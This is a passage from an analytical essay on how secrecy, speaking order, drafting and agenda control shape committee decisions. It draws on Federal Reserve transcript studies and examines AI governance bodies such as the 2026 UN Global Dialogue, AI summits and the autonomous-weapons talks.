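If a delegate asks for sixty days in an open meeting, his voters know he is loyal. A delegate who cares enough about his reputation will therefore ask for sixty, and the other delegates will never learn what he knew. In a closed meeting, his voters would see only the final text. Since forty states negotiated it, they could infer little about his loyalty from a thirty-day rule.

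Privacy could also help experts, who may not want to be seen thinking aloud. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1993 that members needed to be able to try out half-formed ideas. He feared that if they had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The main argument on the other side is that people prepare better when they expect others to judge their work. Economists call this discipline.

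A closed meeting can also distort a decision. Swank and colleagues model a committee of three who want to make the right decision but also want to look competent. Suppose they are experts deciding whether to recommend delaying a new AI model, and that a delay is only justified if all three think the model is dangerous. Each expert is either able, and knows the truth, or is guessing. The public sees only the decision. If *s* is the chance beforehand that any one expert is able, the public's estimate afterwards is

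s(1 + 2s + s²) / (1 + 3s²) if they recommend a delay, and

s(7 − 2s − s²) / (7 − 3s²) if they don't.

When *s* is 50%, these come to 64% and 46%. The experts look better after recommending a delay because the public infers that all three agreed, and able experts always agree with each other. If two of them are worried and the third isn't, they will be tempted to recommend the delay anyway and say they were unanimous. (They can't do this every time. If the public expected it, a delay would no longer be a sign that they agreed.)

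### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

From the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped the meetings of the committee that sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. Staff did record over them, but first they typed out what everyone had said and kept a copy. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that these transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, and later agreed to publish transcripts of new meetings too, with a five-year delay.

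This is a good natural experiment because the committee didn't choose the timing and most members were surprised. Researchers can compare what members said when they thought nobody outside would ever know with what they said afterwards.

Meade (2005) used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record how often members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposal. Members who had a vote that year disagreed with him on the interest rate 11.8% of the time, and members without one 19.3%. Using these data, Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members disagreed with the chair less once they knew the transcripts would be published. In a 2004 draft of the same paper, they found this for both the current interest rate and the direction in which policy should lean in future.

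Other things also changed between the two periods, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. If the economy was easier to interpret after 1993, members would have had less to disagree about even if the tapes had stayed secret.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, deal with this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members should care more about publication because outsiders don't yet know how good they are. (Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, once remarked that a young president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors in Washington more mildly.) The study covers four years on either side of the change and follows the 19 people who were members when it happened. In simplified form, it estimates

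behaviour = member's usual level + level at that meeting + *a* × experience + *b* × experience × after,

where "after" is 1 once members knew about the transcripts and 0 before. The level at each meeting absorbs anything that affected everyone, such as a recession. What remains in *b* is the change in how much experience mattered. For the count of numbers that members quoted when discussing the economy, *b* was −0.21 per year of experience. Compared with a colleague who had twenty more years in the Federal Reserve, a newcomer therefore quoted about four more numbers per meeting after the change, when the earlier average was about eight.

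Hansen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a false date, October 1990, when nothing had happened. If newcomers were already diverging from senior members, this test should show it.

| Change for newcomers, relative to members with 20 more years' experience | After October 1993 | After the false date |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted when discussing the economy | +48% | +48% |
| Numbers quoted when discussing the interest rate | +78% | −27% |
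| Statements made when discussing the interest rate | −34% | −19% |
| Questions asked when discussing the interest rate | −52% | −24% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | +3.5% | −0.1% |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The first row is still weak evidence of better preparation, because the estimate for the false date is just as large, though less precise. The second row is stronger evidence. The fall in statements and questions also looks real, though perhaps half of it could have already been under way.

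The effect on disagreement is small and depends somewhat on the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40. When they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, the effect was in the same direction but also not significant.

After 1993, newcomers raised a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepared for weeks. Newcomers changed most in the discussion of the interest rate, where they had to react to Greenspan's opening proposal and kept to a narrower range of topics. This fits both theories, with discipline affecting what members prepared and conformity affecting what they said on the spot. Hansen and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, as evidence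 of conformity.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's choice of topics predicted what colleagues discussed at the next meeting. Newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 1% to 6% relative to veterans', and their influence on Greenspan by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

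But a member can influence which topics come up without influencing the decision. If a newcomer argues that inflation is harmless and Greenspan spends the next meeting explaining why it isn't, the newcomer scores as influential. Newcomers who studied the data harder may also have noticed sooner the topics that others were about to discuss anyway. Hansen and colleagues say their result doesn't show that US monetary policy improved.

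### Less dissent or less bias?

Members may disagree less because they are hiding what they know, or because they are hiding their prejudices. Hiding prejudices could improve a committee's advice, and Iaryczower and colleagues argue that it did. Their data cover 5,570 recommendations at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008.

In their model, a member wants to make the right recommendation but also wants outsiders to think she is an expert. She recommends a high interest rate when

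her belief that inflation is the threat ≥ her own threshold + weight on reputation × reputation gained by recommending a low rate.

Suppose a hawk with a threshold of 40% thinks there is a 45% chance that inflation is the threat. If she didn't care about her reputation, she would recommend the high rate. But everyone knows she is a hawk, so outsiders would see another call for a high rate as habit more than expertise. If a low recommendation would raise their belief that she is an expert by two percentage points, and she gives that gain a weight of 5, her threshold rises by 10 points to 50% and she recommends the low rate.

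If the discussion is secret, outsiders see only the committee's decision, so her recommendation can affect her reputation only if it changes that decision. If it has a one in ten chance of doing so, her threshold rises only to 41%, and she still recommends the high rate.

Someone who thinks setting the rate too high is as bad as setting it too low would want the low rate here, since inflation is probably not the threat. Publication has improved the hawk's advice, and if the chair also wanted a low rate, publication has removed a dissent. Meade and Stasavage would count the same change as a harm.

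Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that this effect outweighed conformity, so publication made recommendations more accurate on average. Publication improved accuracy in recessions, but secrecy did better in booms. A government that feared inflation much more than recession might therefore prefer a closed meeting.

These results depend heavily on the model. A decision counts as "correct" if it fits the state of the economy that the model infers from forecasts and members' recommendations, not what inflation later did. The model also predicts only about 70% of individual recommendations. In the overlapping data López-Moctezuma used to study speaking order, guessing "high" every time was just as accurate, although the two datasets aren't identical.

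The studies also differ on who responds to publicity. The committee has up to seven governors, who work in Washington, and twelve presidents of regional banks. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors other than Greenspan, their main results became stronger, which suggests that presidents worry more about their reputations. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor worries more. They find that publication made governors conform more and presidents conform less, after accounting for agreement that would have occurred anyway. The findings may differ partly because the first study compares newcomers with veterans and the second compares governors with presidents, so they measure different reactions to the same event.

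The presidents' behaviour comes closest in these studies to the posturing Stasavage describes. Once they knew that people at home would read the transcripts, presidents whose regions had high unemployment began asking for lower interest rates. The typical president recommended a rate 0.14 percentage points above the adopted one when regional unemployment was at its lowest relative to the national rate, and 0.14 points below it when regional unemployment was at its highest. Before 1993 there was no clear link between regional unemployment and the presidents' recommendations. Because the committee sets one rate for the whole country, this change probably made their advice worse. Iaryczower and colleagues find that larger regional differences led to more mistakes only when the discussion was public.

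Diplomats answer to a home audience much more directly than regional bank presidents do. The US evidence is therefore a reason to expect more posturing in a public negotiation over AI rules, even if publication made central bankers more accurate on the whole. The delay before publication may also matter, because a transcript released after five years could embarrass a career official, while a minister may have left office by then.

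### Meetings before the meeting

Members who can't talk freely in the meeting may talk before it. In the Netherlands, politicians often promise open debate during election campaigns and then settle matters privately before parliament meets.

Swank and colleagues extend their three-member model to this case. If the public can watch the three experts discuss the AI model, the experts can't pretend to have been unanimous, so they have no reason to distort the decision. But they would still rather hide their disagreement, and they can do so by meeting privately beforehand and agreeing on a recommendation. If all three attend the private meeting, the public meeting has the same result as a closed one.

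The outcome can be worse if only two of the three experts attend the pre-meeting, because they settle the matter without hearing the third, whose test may have been the one that mattered. Swank and colleagues conclude that an open meeting preceded by a partial pre-meeting is typically worse for the public than a meeting that is closed outright, although it gives outsiders a better idea of which members hold which views.

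They argue that this happened at the Federal Reserve after 1993, citing Meade's data and anecdotes. But members would also have disagreed less in the official meeting if they had simply become more cautious, so the data can't easily separate the two explanations. US practice discouraged the whole committee from meeting in advance, but one-to-one conversations were possible. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the 1990s, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Meyer joined after 1993, so his account doesn't show whether the visits were a response to publication.

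Governors had offices in the same building as the chair, whereas most presidents worked hundreds of miles away. Iaryczower and colleagues find that governors' disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points after the change, more than twice as much as presidents'. We would expect this if governors had started raising their disagreements with the chair in private. The model leaves out private conversations and explains the difference by reputation. Hansen and colleagues' results for newcomers are harder to explain by private conversation, since they hold up when governors are excluded.

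In an AI body, the states most able to hold a useful pre-meeting are those with staff in the right city and something to trade. Opening the official session to cameras could therefore leave small states worse off, because the discussion would take place beforehand, without them. They might at least have taken part if it had been held in a closed official session.

### Early speakers and drafters in a closed room

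No study seems to have tested whether secrecy changes the advantage of speaking first, so the argument here is an inference from the models and from evidence from the Federal Reserve.

Delegates who can concede without embarrassment should move further towards the views they hear. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's averaging model, larger moves help the first speaker. In the five-state example, the choice of first speaker mattered almost six times as much when everyone moved halfway towards each speaker as when they moved a tenth of the way. Secrecy would have the same effect if it made delegates that much more flexible.

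Experts may instead follow an early speaker more closely in public if they fear looking foolish more than looking weak. Greenspan spoke first in the interest-rate discussion, and newcomers seem to have agreed with him slightly more after 1993. But they may have been deferring to his role as chair rather than to his place in the speaking order. Members also began to give longer, more scripted statements, which leave little room to respond to other speakers.

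Secrecy probably helps drafters and gatekeepers more reliably than it helps early speakers. In the invented Geneva meeting, State B wrote "where appropriate" into the draft. If every draft is public and names its author, a journalist or a rival company can ask State B why. If only the final text is published, outsiders can't tell which of the forty states added the phrase, and none of them has to defend it. Secrecy also protects an organiser who leaves a subject off the agenda. States drafted part of the Council of Europe's AI convention behind closed doors, so outsiders have the same difficulty working out who was responsible for what.

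Delegates who attended the drafting still know who wrote what, but a state that joins late or couldn't send anyone to the drafting group knows hardly more than the public does.

### When a few states hold the evidence

Governments have good reasons to keep some AI test results secret. A full account of how a model broke into a computer network could teach others to do the same. If testers publish their questions, developers may train future models on them, deliberately or not, which would make the test results unreliable. Companies may also require testers to protect trade secrets in exchange for access.

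When a member presents secret evidence, the others have to judge it by who presented it. Suppose delegates think there is a 20% chance that a new model can attack power grids, and State C announces that its secret tests show the model can.

| What the other delegates know | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% |
| C would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false | 22% |
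| C would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false | 43% |
| C shows them a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones | 82% |

The second row might describe a state whose own companies would gain from restrictions on a rival's model. Delegates have good reason to ignore such a state's claims, even when they are true. They could also ignore an honest state that has no record in AI testing, so secrecy adds to the influence of states that others already trust.

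A state with secret evidence can also choose which results to mention. If C runs ten independent tests on a harmless model and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, there is a 65% chance that at least one gives one. C can then truthfully report an alarm. The other states also need to know about the tests that raised no alarm, but C decides whether to tell them. This gatekeeping over evidence works even if the agenda and the draft are completely open.

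In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told an open meeting of the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He presented secret intelligence, including recordings and satellite images, but other members couldn't question the informants behind some of his claims. Several members remained unconvinced, and the Council never authorised the invasion that followed. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons.

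One response is to let an international body see the evidence and keep it secret. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that states often hold back what they know about rule-breaking because revealing it would expose their sources or commercial secrets, and that they share more with organisations that can protect it. A small technical staff could check C's tests and tell the other members whether the tests support C's claim. The members would then have to trust the staff instead of C, which is an improvement only if C doesn't choose the staff or supply everything they see.

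Any delegation can check a disputed sentence in a climate summary against the full report. Confidential evidence would also weaken this safeguard for AI summaries. If the evidence for a sentence were in a classified annex, a delegate without access couldn't tell whether the scientists were defending the evidence or the state that supplied it.

Joint testing, which the international network of AI institutes already does, reduces this dependence among participating institutes because each can compare its results with the others'. It helps governments outside the network much less, because they still have to decide whether to believe its members.

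## Who has set the agenda and the text in AI bodies so far?

Outsiders can see much of how AI bodies chose their topics, though they may never see the test results that governments share in confidence. The fullest record comes from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN has published the programme, the written submissions, many of the speeches and the co-chairs' summary.

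### Seven themes become four

The co-chairs had little say over the subjects. The General Assembly had already fixed seven themes in resolution 79/325, whose negotiation Spain and Costa Rica led, according to a press briefing in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Before the meeting, the organisers asked governments, companies and other groups to choose up to four of these themes that mattered most to them, on a form that OECD (2026) filled in. The form had no theme for AI's electricity use.

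More than 1,500 submissions arrived. Civil society sent the largest share, and more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online).

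If these rankings come from the question on the form, they measure how many respondents included a theme, not how much they cared about it. For example, four of ten governments might care most about safety, three about human rights and three about open-source software. If all ten also ticked capacity-building, it could rank first without being anyone's top priority.

The co-chairs then grouped the seven themes into four clusters, one for each thematic discussion. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, pointed out that the proposed clusters appeared only after the consultation form (CCG and GNI, 2026). Early respondents therefore couldn't know which themes would share a session.

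Some titles changed between versions. In the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the first cluster dealt with the "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" of AI. A later version, on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, restored the words "ethical", "linguistic" and "technical" from the resolution. The main session for governments was originally called "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches". By July, its title was "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches", which dropped the word "governance" and added "benefits".

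The published versions don't show who asked for these changes. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the clusters as the product of careful political work to keep all member states on board. Returning to the resolution's wording would have been an easy way to do that, since every government had already allowed that wording to pass. The new session title is harder to explain, because either a government that wanted less regulation or one that wanted more help with AI could have asked for it.

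### Scientists first, then presidents

The draft programme gave governments an hour to speak before the UN's scientific panel presented its report. In the final programme, the panel went first, and the governments' morning session grew from one hour to two (eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). In principle, the new order let ministers respond to the evidence, and Luxembourg's prime minister did refer to the panel's presentation. But the panel had released its report days earlier, so he could have read it beforehand anyway.

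The change also favoured governments on the last afternoon. The draft had set aside three hours for two plenary discussions among governments, companies and other groups. These became one session of an hour and a half, and governments got another hour and a half for their own statements.

States signed up to speak. Each speaker had three minutes, or five if they were a head of state or government, a deputy prime minister or speaking for a group. The organisers warned that microphones would switch off automatically. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Estonia's president spoke first and El Salvador's vice president second. The presidents of Georgia and of Libya's Presidential Council followed, then the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini, then deputy prime ministers from Poland, Kazakhstan and Lesotho.

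The two co-chairs' countries went first. After that, the order followed the speakers' rank and had little to do with their countries' power in AI. Eswatini spoke on the first day and Germany, which had sent a minister, on the second. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office. A state that sends a junior official probably gets a later turn, but it may have sent one because it expected little from the meeting, so speaking order is poor evidence of influence.

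A state low on the list could also miss its turn. Delegations came from 163 countries, and giving each three minutes would have taken more than eight hours. The draft programme gave governments two and a half hours for plenary statements, enough for fifty three-minute speeches. The organisers added time, but El Salvador's co-chair, Egriselda López, still told the closing session that she hoped there would be more time to hear all the speakers.

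### What reached the summary

The co-chairs published their summary in September. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The areas correspond to the four clusters, but three of the clusters combined two themes, and the summary's list includes only one theme from each of those three.

| Themes in the resolution | Cluster at the meeting | What the areas of convergence mention |
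|---|---|---|
| Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI opportunities and implications | AI's promise, and its wide-ranging implications |
| Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps, but not open source |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; compatible approaches to governance | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Compatible approaches, but not safe systems |
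| Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights | Human rights, especially for children, but not transparency or oversight |

None of the four areas is devoted to the first choice of most non-government groups, though the first area advises weighing AI's opportunities against its risks. Governments' first choice appears in two of the areas. Governments seem to have prevailed, which fits Natorski's argument that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda of AI bodies even when many other groups take part.

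The co-chairs were listing points on which views were converging, so a less political explanation is that a theme could be left out because governments disagree about what to do, even if they all consider it urgent. They may agree that poor countries need computers, for example, but disagree about who should test frontier AI. The summary acknowledges that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The four areas are also only its headlines, so a theme missing from them may appear in the longer account of the discussions.

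Still, Estonia's co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had given safety more prominence on the last day. He told the closing session that the safety discussion had returned to the idea of a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The areas of convergence listed two months later don't include that idea. Either the co-chairs decided that it had too little support or somebody objected in the meantime, but the public record doesn't show which.

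António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke before any national delegation, but most of what he asked for was left out of the areas of convergence. He put safety first among his priorities and called for common baselines for frontier systems. He also asked for a pledge on child safety, disclosure of AI's environmental footprint and a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control. Of these, only the protection of children was included. It might have been included without him, because the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had issued a declaration on protecting minors online three weeks earlier, and the scientific panel had also covered the subject.

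The ban on autonomous weapons had little chance of being included, because the resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military uses. Luxembourg's prime minister ignored that limit when he called for humans to keep control of life-and-death decisions in war. The environment had a stronger case, since the resolution doesn't exclude it, the panel reported on it, and Tammsaar said at the close that it was "not a side topic", but it isn't in the four areas either. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asks for the second Dialogue to name the environment as a priority.

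By contrast, the co-chairs listed human rights as an area of convergence, but the governments' statements differed on them. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the published statements. Those of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China contain no reference to human rights, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay refer to them explicitly.

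A critic could say that they counted silence as agreement, but the whole Assembly had accepted human rights as a theme of the Dialogue, and a group's statement may leave out something its members support. For example, the prime minister of Eswatini, a member of the Group of 77, said that algorithms must adhere to human rights standards.

The co-chairs may have favoured their own countries in small ways, such as in choosing which words to repeat. But the summary's emphasis on capacity matches what governments had asked for in writing, and co-chairs from almost any two countries might have written something similar. Tammsaar ended his closing speech with a measure of success, using AI wisely rather than first, that he said Estonia's president had also used. López quoted a small country's representative who had said that they weren't there to be a footnote. El Salvador had also joined Pax Silica,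 a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in late June, so its co-chair was slightly less detached from the leading AI powers than the country's size suggests.

### A harder job for the second co-chairs

In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea for the second Dialogue, on 3–4 May 2027 in New York (United Nations). The first co-chairs only had to describe what people said, but the new ones must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027.

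A government that disliked the first summary could ignore it, because it represented only two ambassadors' views. It will have more reason to contest a text it is supposed to have agreed to. The choice of priorities and the wording of the first draft should therefore matter more in 2027 than they did in 2026.

It may also be harder to tell whether the co-chairs had any influence. South Korea has large AI and chip companies, hosted an AI summit in 2024 and belongs to the international network of government AI institutes. If the common understandings resemble its policies, that might be because it was a co-chair, because it has expertise or because many other governments have copied those policies.

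The future of the Dialogue is also a question for the agenda. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that there were more than five hundred written submissions in favour of continuing the process after July 2026, but that its current mandate covers only one more meeting. Participants in a meeting organised by the Global Network Initiative asked to know how the agenda and the inputs take shape (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

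### Hosts choose the subject of a summit

The governments that host AI summits have more freedom than the co-chairs in Geneva, because no resolution sets their themes. Britain devoted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, mostly to the dangers of frontier AI. France, which hosted in February 2025 with India as co-chair, called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more time to jobs, investment, the environment and AI that serves the public. Safety became one subject among several, without a vote on the change.

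About sixty countries, including China, endorsed the closing statement in Paris. The United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. In his speech, the US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

Under a consensus rule, either country could have blocked the statement. At a summit, the host can publish it with fewer signatories, so refusing to sign takes some prestige from France but doesn't change the text. The two countries may still have influenced the wording by obtaining changes before deciding that these weren't enough, but outsiders can't tell without the successive drafts.

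A year later, India hosted the next summit in New Delhi and chose the themes of people, planet and progress. More than eighty countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Both had the same governments as in 2025, so a change of leader can't explain why they signed. India's text relied on voluntary initiatives, which made it easy to accept. The two governments may also have wanted to please India for reasons unrelated to AI, such as trade. The comparison suggests that a host can win back reluctant states by asking less of them, but it covers only two summits.

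France hosted again in June 2026, when the G7 met in Évian. It invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. In May, on the sidelines of a meeting of digital ministers, the G7 had updated a scheme under which AI companies report on how they manage risks. The leaders' texts didn't mention the scheme, according to Tanner and colleagues. Any of the seven governments could have wanted that omission, so France's role as chair doesn't show that France was responsible for it.

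A state can also create a forum and so decide its purpose. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. China's founding role gives it an early say over the organisation's purpose, membership and staff, though governments that dislike the result can decline to join.

### A treaty drafted without observers

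The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only treaty among these texts. The Council's member states negotiated it from 2022 to 2024 with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, chaired the negotiating committee. Outsiders were kept out of much of the drafting.

Civil-society groups had seats in the committee as observers, but in early 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that governments had moved the drafting to a smaller group open only to states that might join the treaty. It attributed the change to the United States, which reportedly did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to non-governmental groups. The observers could still comment in the full committee, but on text that states had already worked on.

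The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to press reports, the United States and several other countries wanted it to bind public authorities and let each government decide whether to apply it to companies as well. The European Commission and many civil-society groups wanted it to cover companies from the start. A draft the Council published in December 2023 set out alternative versions of the clause on companies.

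The final text is a compromise. Every party must address the risks from companies but can choose how, and Norway and Ukraine have already chosen different ways. This gives governments a great deal of discretion, which was reportedly the main thing the United States wanted.

The United States isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so it had no vote when the member states adopted the AI treaty. Its influence probably came from the possibility that it would not join, as did that of the seabed-mining countries at the Law of the Sea conference. It signed in September 2024 but has not ratified the treaty.

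This account depends on leaks and a comparison of published drafts. The drafts show that a clause changed between two dates, but not which government was responsible. The European Commission was negotiating its own AI Act at the same time and had reasons to avoid a treaty that conflicted with it, so some of the discretion that looks like an American victory may also have suited the Europeans.

### Autonomous weapons and the single objector

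The UN expert group on autonomous weapons is the clearest example of the effects of consensus. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, has been revising a single document, known as the rolling text, since 2024. After each round of talks he issues a new version meant to reflect what delegations said. The text would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war and set conditions on the rest.

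The chair has real influence over the wording. For years, many states wanted a requirement of "meaningful human control" over weapons, while the United States preferred to talk about human judgment. The rolling text combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets both sides keep negotiating.

But neither the chair alone nor a majority can turn the text into a rule. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. In a body that votes, they could have called a vote to see whether others would join them. Here, their statement had no formal effect as long as other states disagreed.

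The UN General Assembly, which does vote, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. This majority overstates the support for a treaty, because the resolution mainly called for more consultations, and a state can favour talks while opposing a ban. Russia voted against the resolution, and the United States and India have also at times resisted starting negotiations on a binding treaty.

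An objector can hold up the group's formal work before it reaches a substantive decision. In March 2022, Russia refused to let the group adopt its agenda, complaining that flight bans after its invasion of Ukraine had kept its experts away. Delegates had to talk informally instead of holding the formal meeting they had travelled to attend.

The group's 2023 mandate asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could discuss what a treaty might contain but not decide that the instrument would be a treaty. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review from Germany's internet registry, listed the September 2026 meeting as the group's final session. Ziegler's report described the outcome of that meeting as minimal consensus. The group received a new two-year mandate in November.

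Supporters of a treaty made some progress, since the group now works on an instrument and not merely on its elements. Opponents kept open until at least 2028 the main question of whether the instrument should bind states. In the meantime, armies can keep buying such weapons, which suits states content with existing law. Speaking early or often wouldn't have changed this, because the outcome depended on the ability to withhold agreement.

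It is harder to tell which states caused each compromise, because several may share an objection that only one voices, as with Saudi Arabia in the climate talks.

### Two names for one dialogue

The talks between the United States and China have no published procedure. Few details were public when Romania's representative welcomed "the bilateral dialogue underway between leading AI powers" at the Geneva meeting in July 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. A Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

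According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The American name suggests talks about the most advanced future systems. The Chinese name could cover anything connected with AI, possibly including American restrictions on selling chips to China. This reading of what each government wants is a guess, because neither has published a joint agenda and the names may just reflect how each wanted to present the summit at home. Each government controlled its own announcement, but we can't tell from this which of them proposed the topics.

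### Are the records good enough for a proper study?

| Body | Order of speakers | Drafts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Mostly public | Programme drafts, but not drafts of the summary | Plenaries and thematic sessions |
| AI summits | Public speeches only | Rarely, except through leaks | Public speeches only |
| Council of Europe convention | Not public for the drafting group | Several published versions | None of the drafting group |
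| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | Public for formal meetings | Successive versions of the rolling text | Formal meetings, but not informal talks |
| US–China dialogue | Not public | None | None |

The Global Dialogue's records have flaws that a researcher could mostly work around. The transcripts are not official records. Speech-recognition software produced them, and they misspell names, including those of both co-chairs. The UN shortened one recording from 4 hours 3 minutes to 3 hours 38 minutes after the software transcribed it, so the audio and transcript no longer match. The published statements are a better source. Their file names contain numbers that appear to follow the speaking order, with the Group of 77 and China at 10 and Finland at 64.

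With these, a researcher could check whether the summary resembles the early statements more than the late ones, or the governments' submissions more than everyone else's. But there has been only one meeting and one summary, and rank determined much of the speaking order. The researcher would also lack the co-chairs' own drafts and any comments governments sent them between July and September, when most of the influence on the text could have occurred.

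The autonomous-weapons group is a better place to study drafting. It has met repeatedly with many of the same delegations, and each new version of the rolling text follows a round of recorded statements. A researcher could match changes in the text to the states that had asked for them and see whose requests the chair accepted, including requests for deletions. This method would still miss requests made in informal talks, so a delegation that won a change there would look as if it had never asked for it.

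## Which procedures reduce the advantage, and at what cost?

Each procedure reduces a particular kind of advantage, if it works at all. If the organisers of the invented Geneva meeting had drawn lots for the speaking order, for example, State C would probably have lost the first slot, but State B's "where appropriate" would still have been in the draft. Many of these procedures already exist, but hardly anyone has checked whether they changed a decision.

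| Advantage | Procedure | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking early | Random or rotating order | Models only | A badly informed member may go first |
| Speaking early | Junior members first | Models only, with mixed results | Juniors who agree can silence a better expert |
| Speaking early | Written positions before discussion | Tests with experts and students | Leaks, and positions that harden |
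| Speaking early | Alternating votes | One model only | Works only for choices between two options |
| Drafting | Co-chairs from different groups | No direct test | Slower, and may lose a skilled broker |
| Drafting | Competing drafts | Single cases | Delay |
| Drafting | Public record of amendments | Indirect, from central-bank transcripts | Bargaining moves elsewhere |
| Gatekeeping | A minority can add an agenda item | Single cases | Crowded agendas |
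| Expertise | Shared technical briefing | No direct test | Whoever writes it gains influence |
| Expertise | Help for small delegations | Indirect, from the IMF board | Money |

### Changing who speaks first

The UN General Assembly already uses a partial lottery for roll-call votes. Its president draws the name of the country that votes first, and the rest follow in English alphabetical order. Because only the starting point is random, Uruguay always votes straight after the United States unless Uruguay is drawn. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert also consider picking only a starting point in a list an imperfect substitute for a full draw.

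Rotation eventually gives every state the first slot, but a state that knows when its turn will come may try to postpone the item it cares about until then.

Having junior members speak first requires knowing who is junior. In an AI body, a small country's ambassador might outrank a large country's technical adviser and still be easier to intimidate. The gain may also be small, as it was when López-Moctezuma simulated a different speaking order at the Federal Reserve.

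At the International Court of Justice, each judge circulates a written note on the case, and the judges then normally state their views in reverse order of seniority. The notes probably matter more than the order, because each judge has taken a position before hearing the other judges speak.

Governments may find this harder than judges do, because a ministry will struggle to accept sixty days after it has put ninety in writing and a newspaper has reported it.

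### Taking votes from each side in turn

Boyer-Kassem and Imbert propose a different remedy for yes-or-no votes, but they have tested it only in a model. Suppose five experts vote aloud in turn on whether to issue a warning. Their private support, from 0 to 1, is 0.18, 0.48, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.76, so three lean towards yes. Each expert gives equal weight to their own view and the average of the votes so far, counting a no as 0.25 and a yes as 0.75.

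If they vote in the order 0.48, 0.76, 0.18, 0.58, 0.59, the warning fails by four votes to one. If the last two swap places, it passes by three to two. The minority wins in 38 of the 120 possible orders, so a random draw would still go wrong almost a third of the time.

Under the proposed procedure, the chair asks whether anyone will vote no, then whether anyone will vote yes, and keeps alternating. When nobody answers a call, all the remaining votes go to the other side. This keeps the count nearly level, so hesitant members feel less pressure. In the example, the majority wins whichever side the chair calls first.

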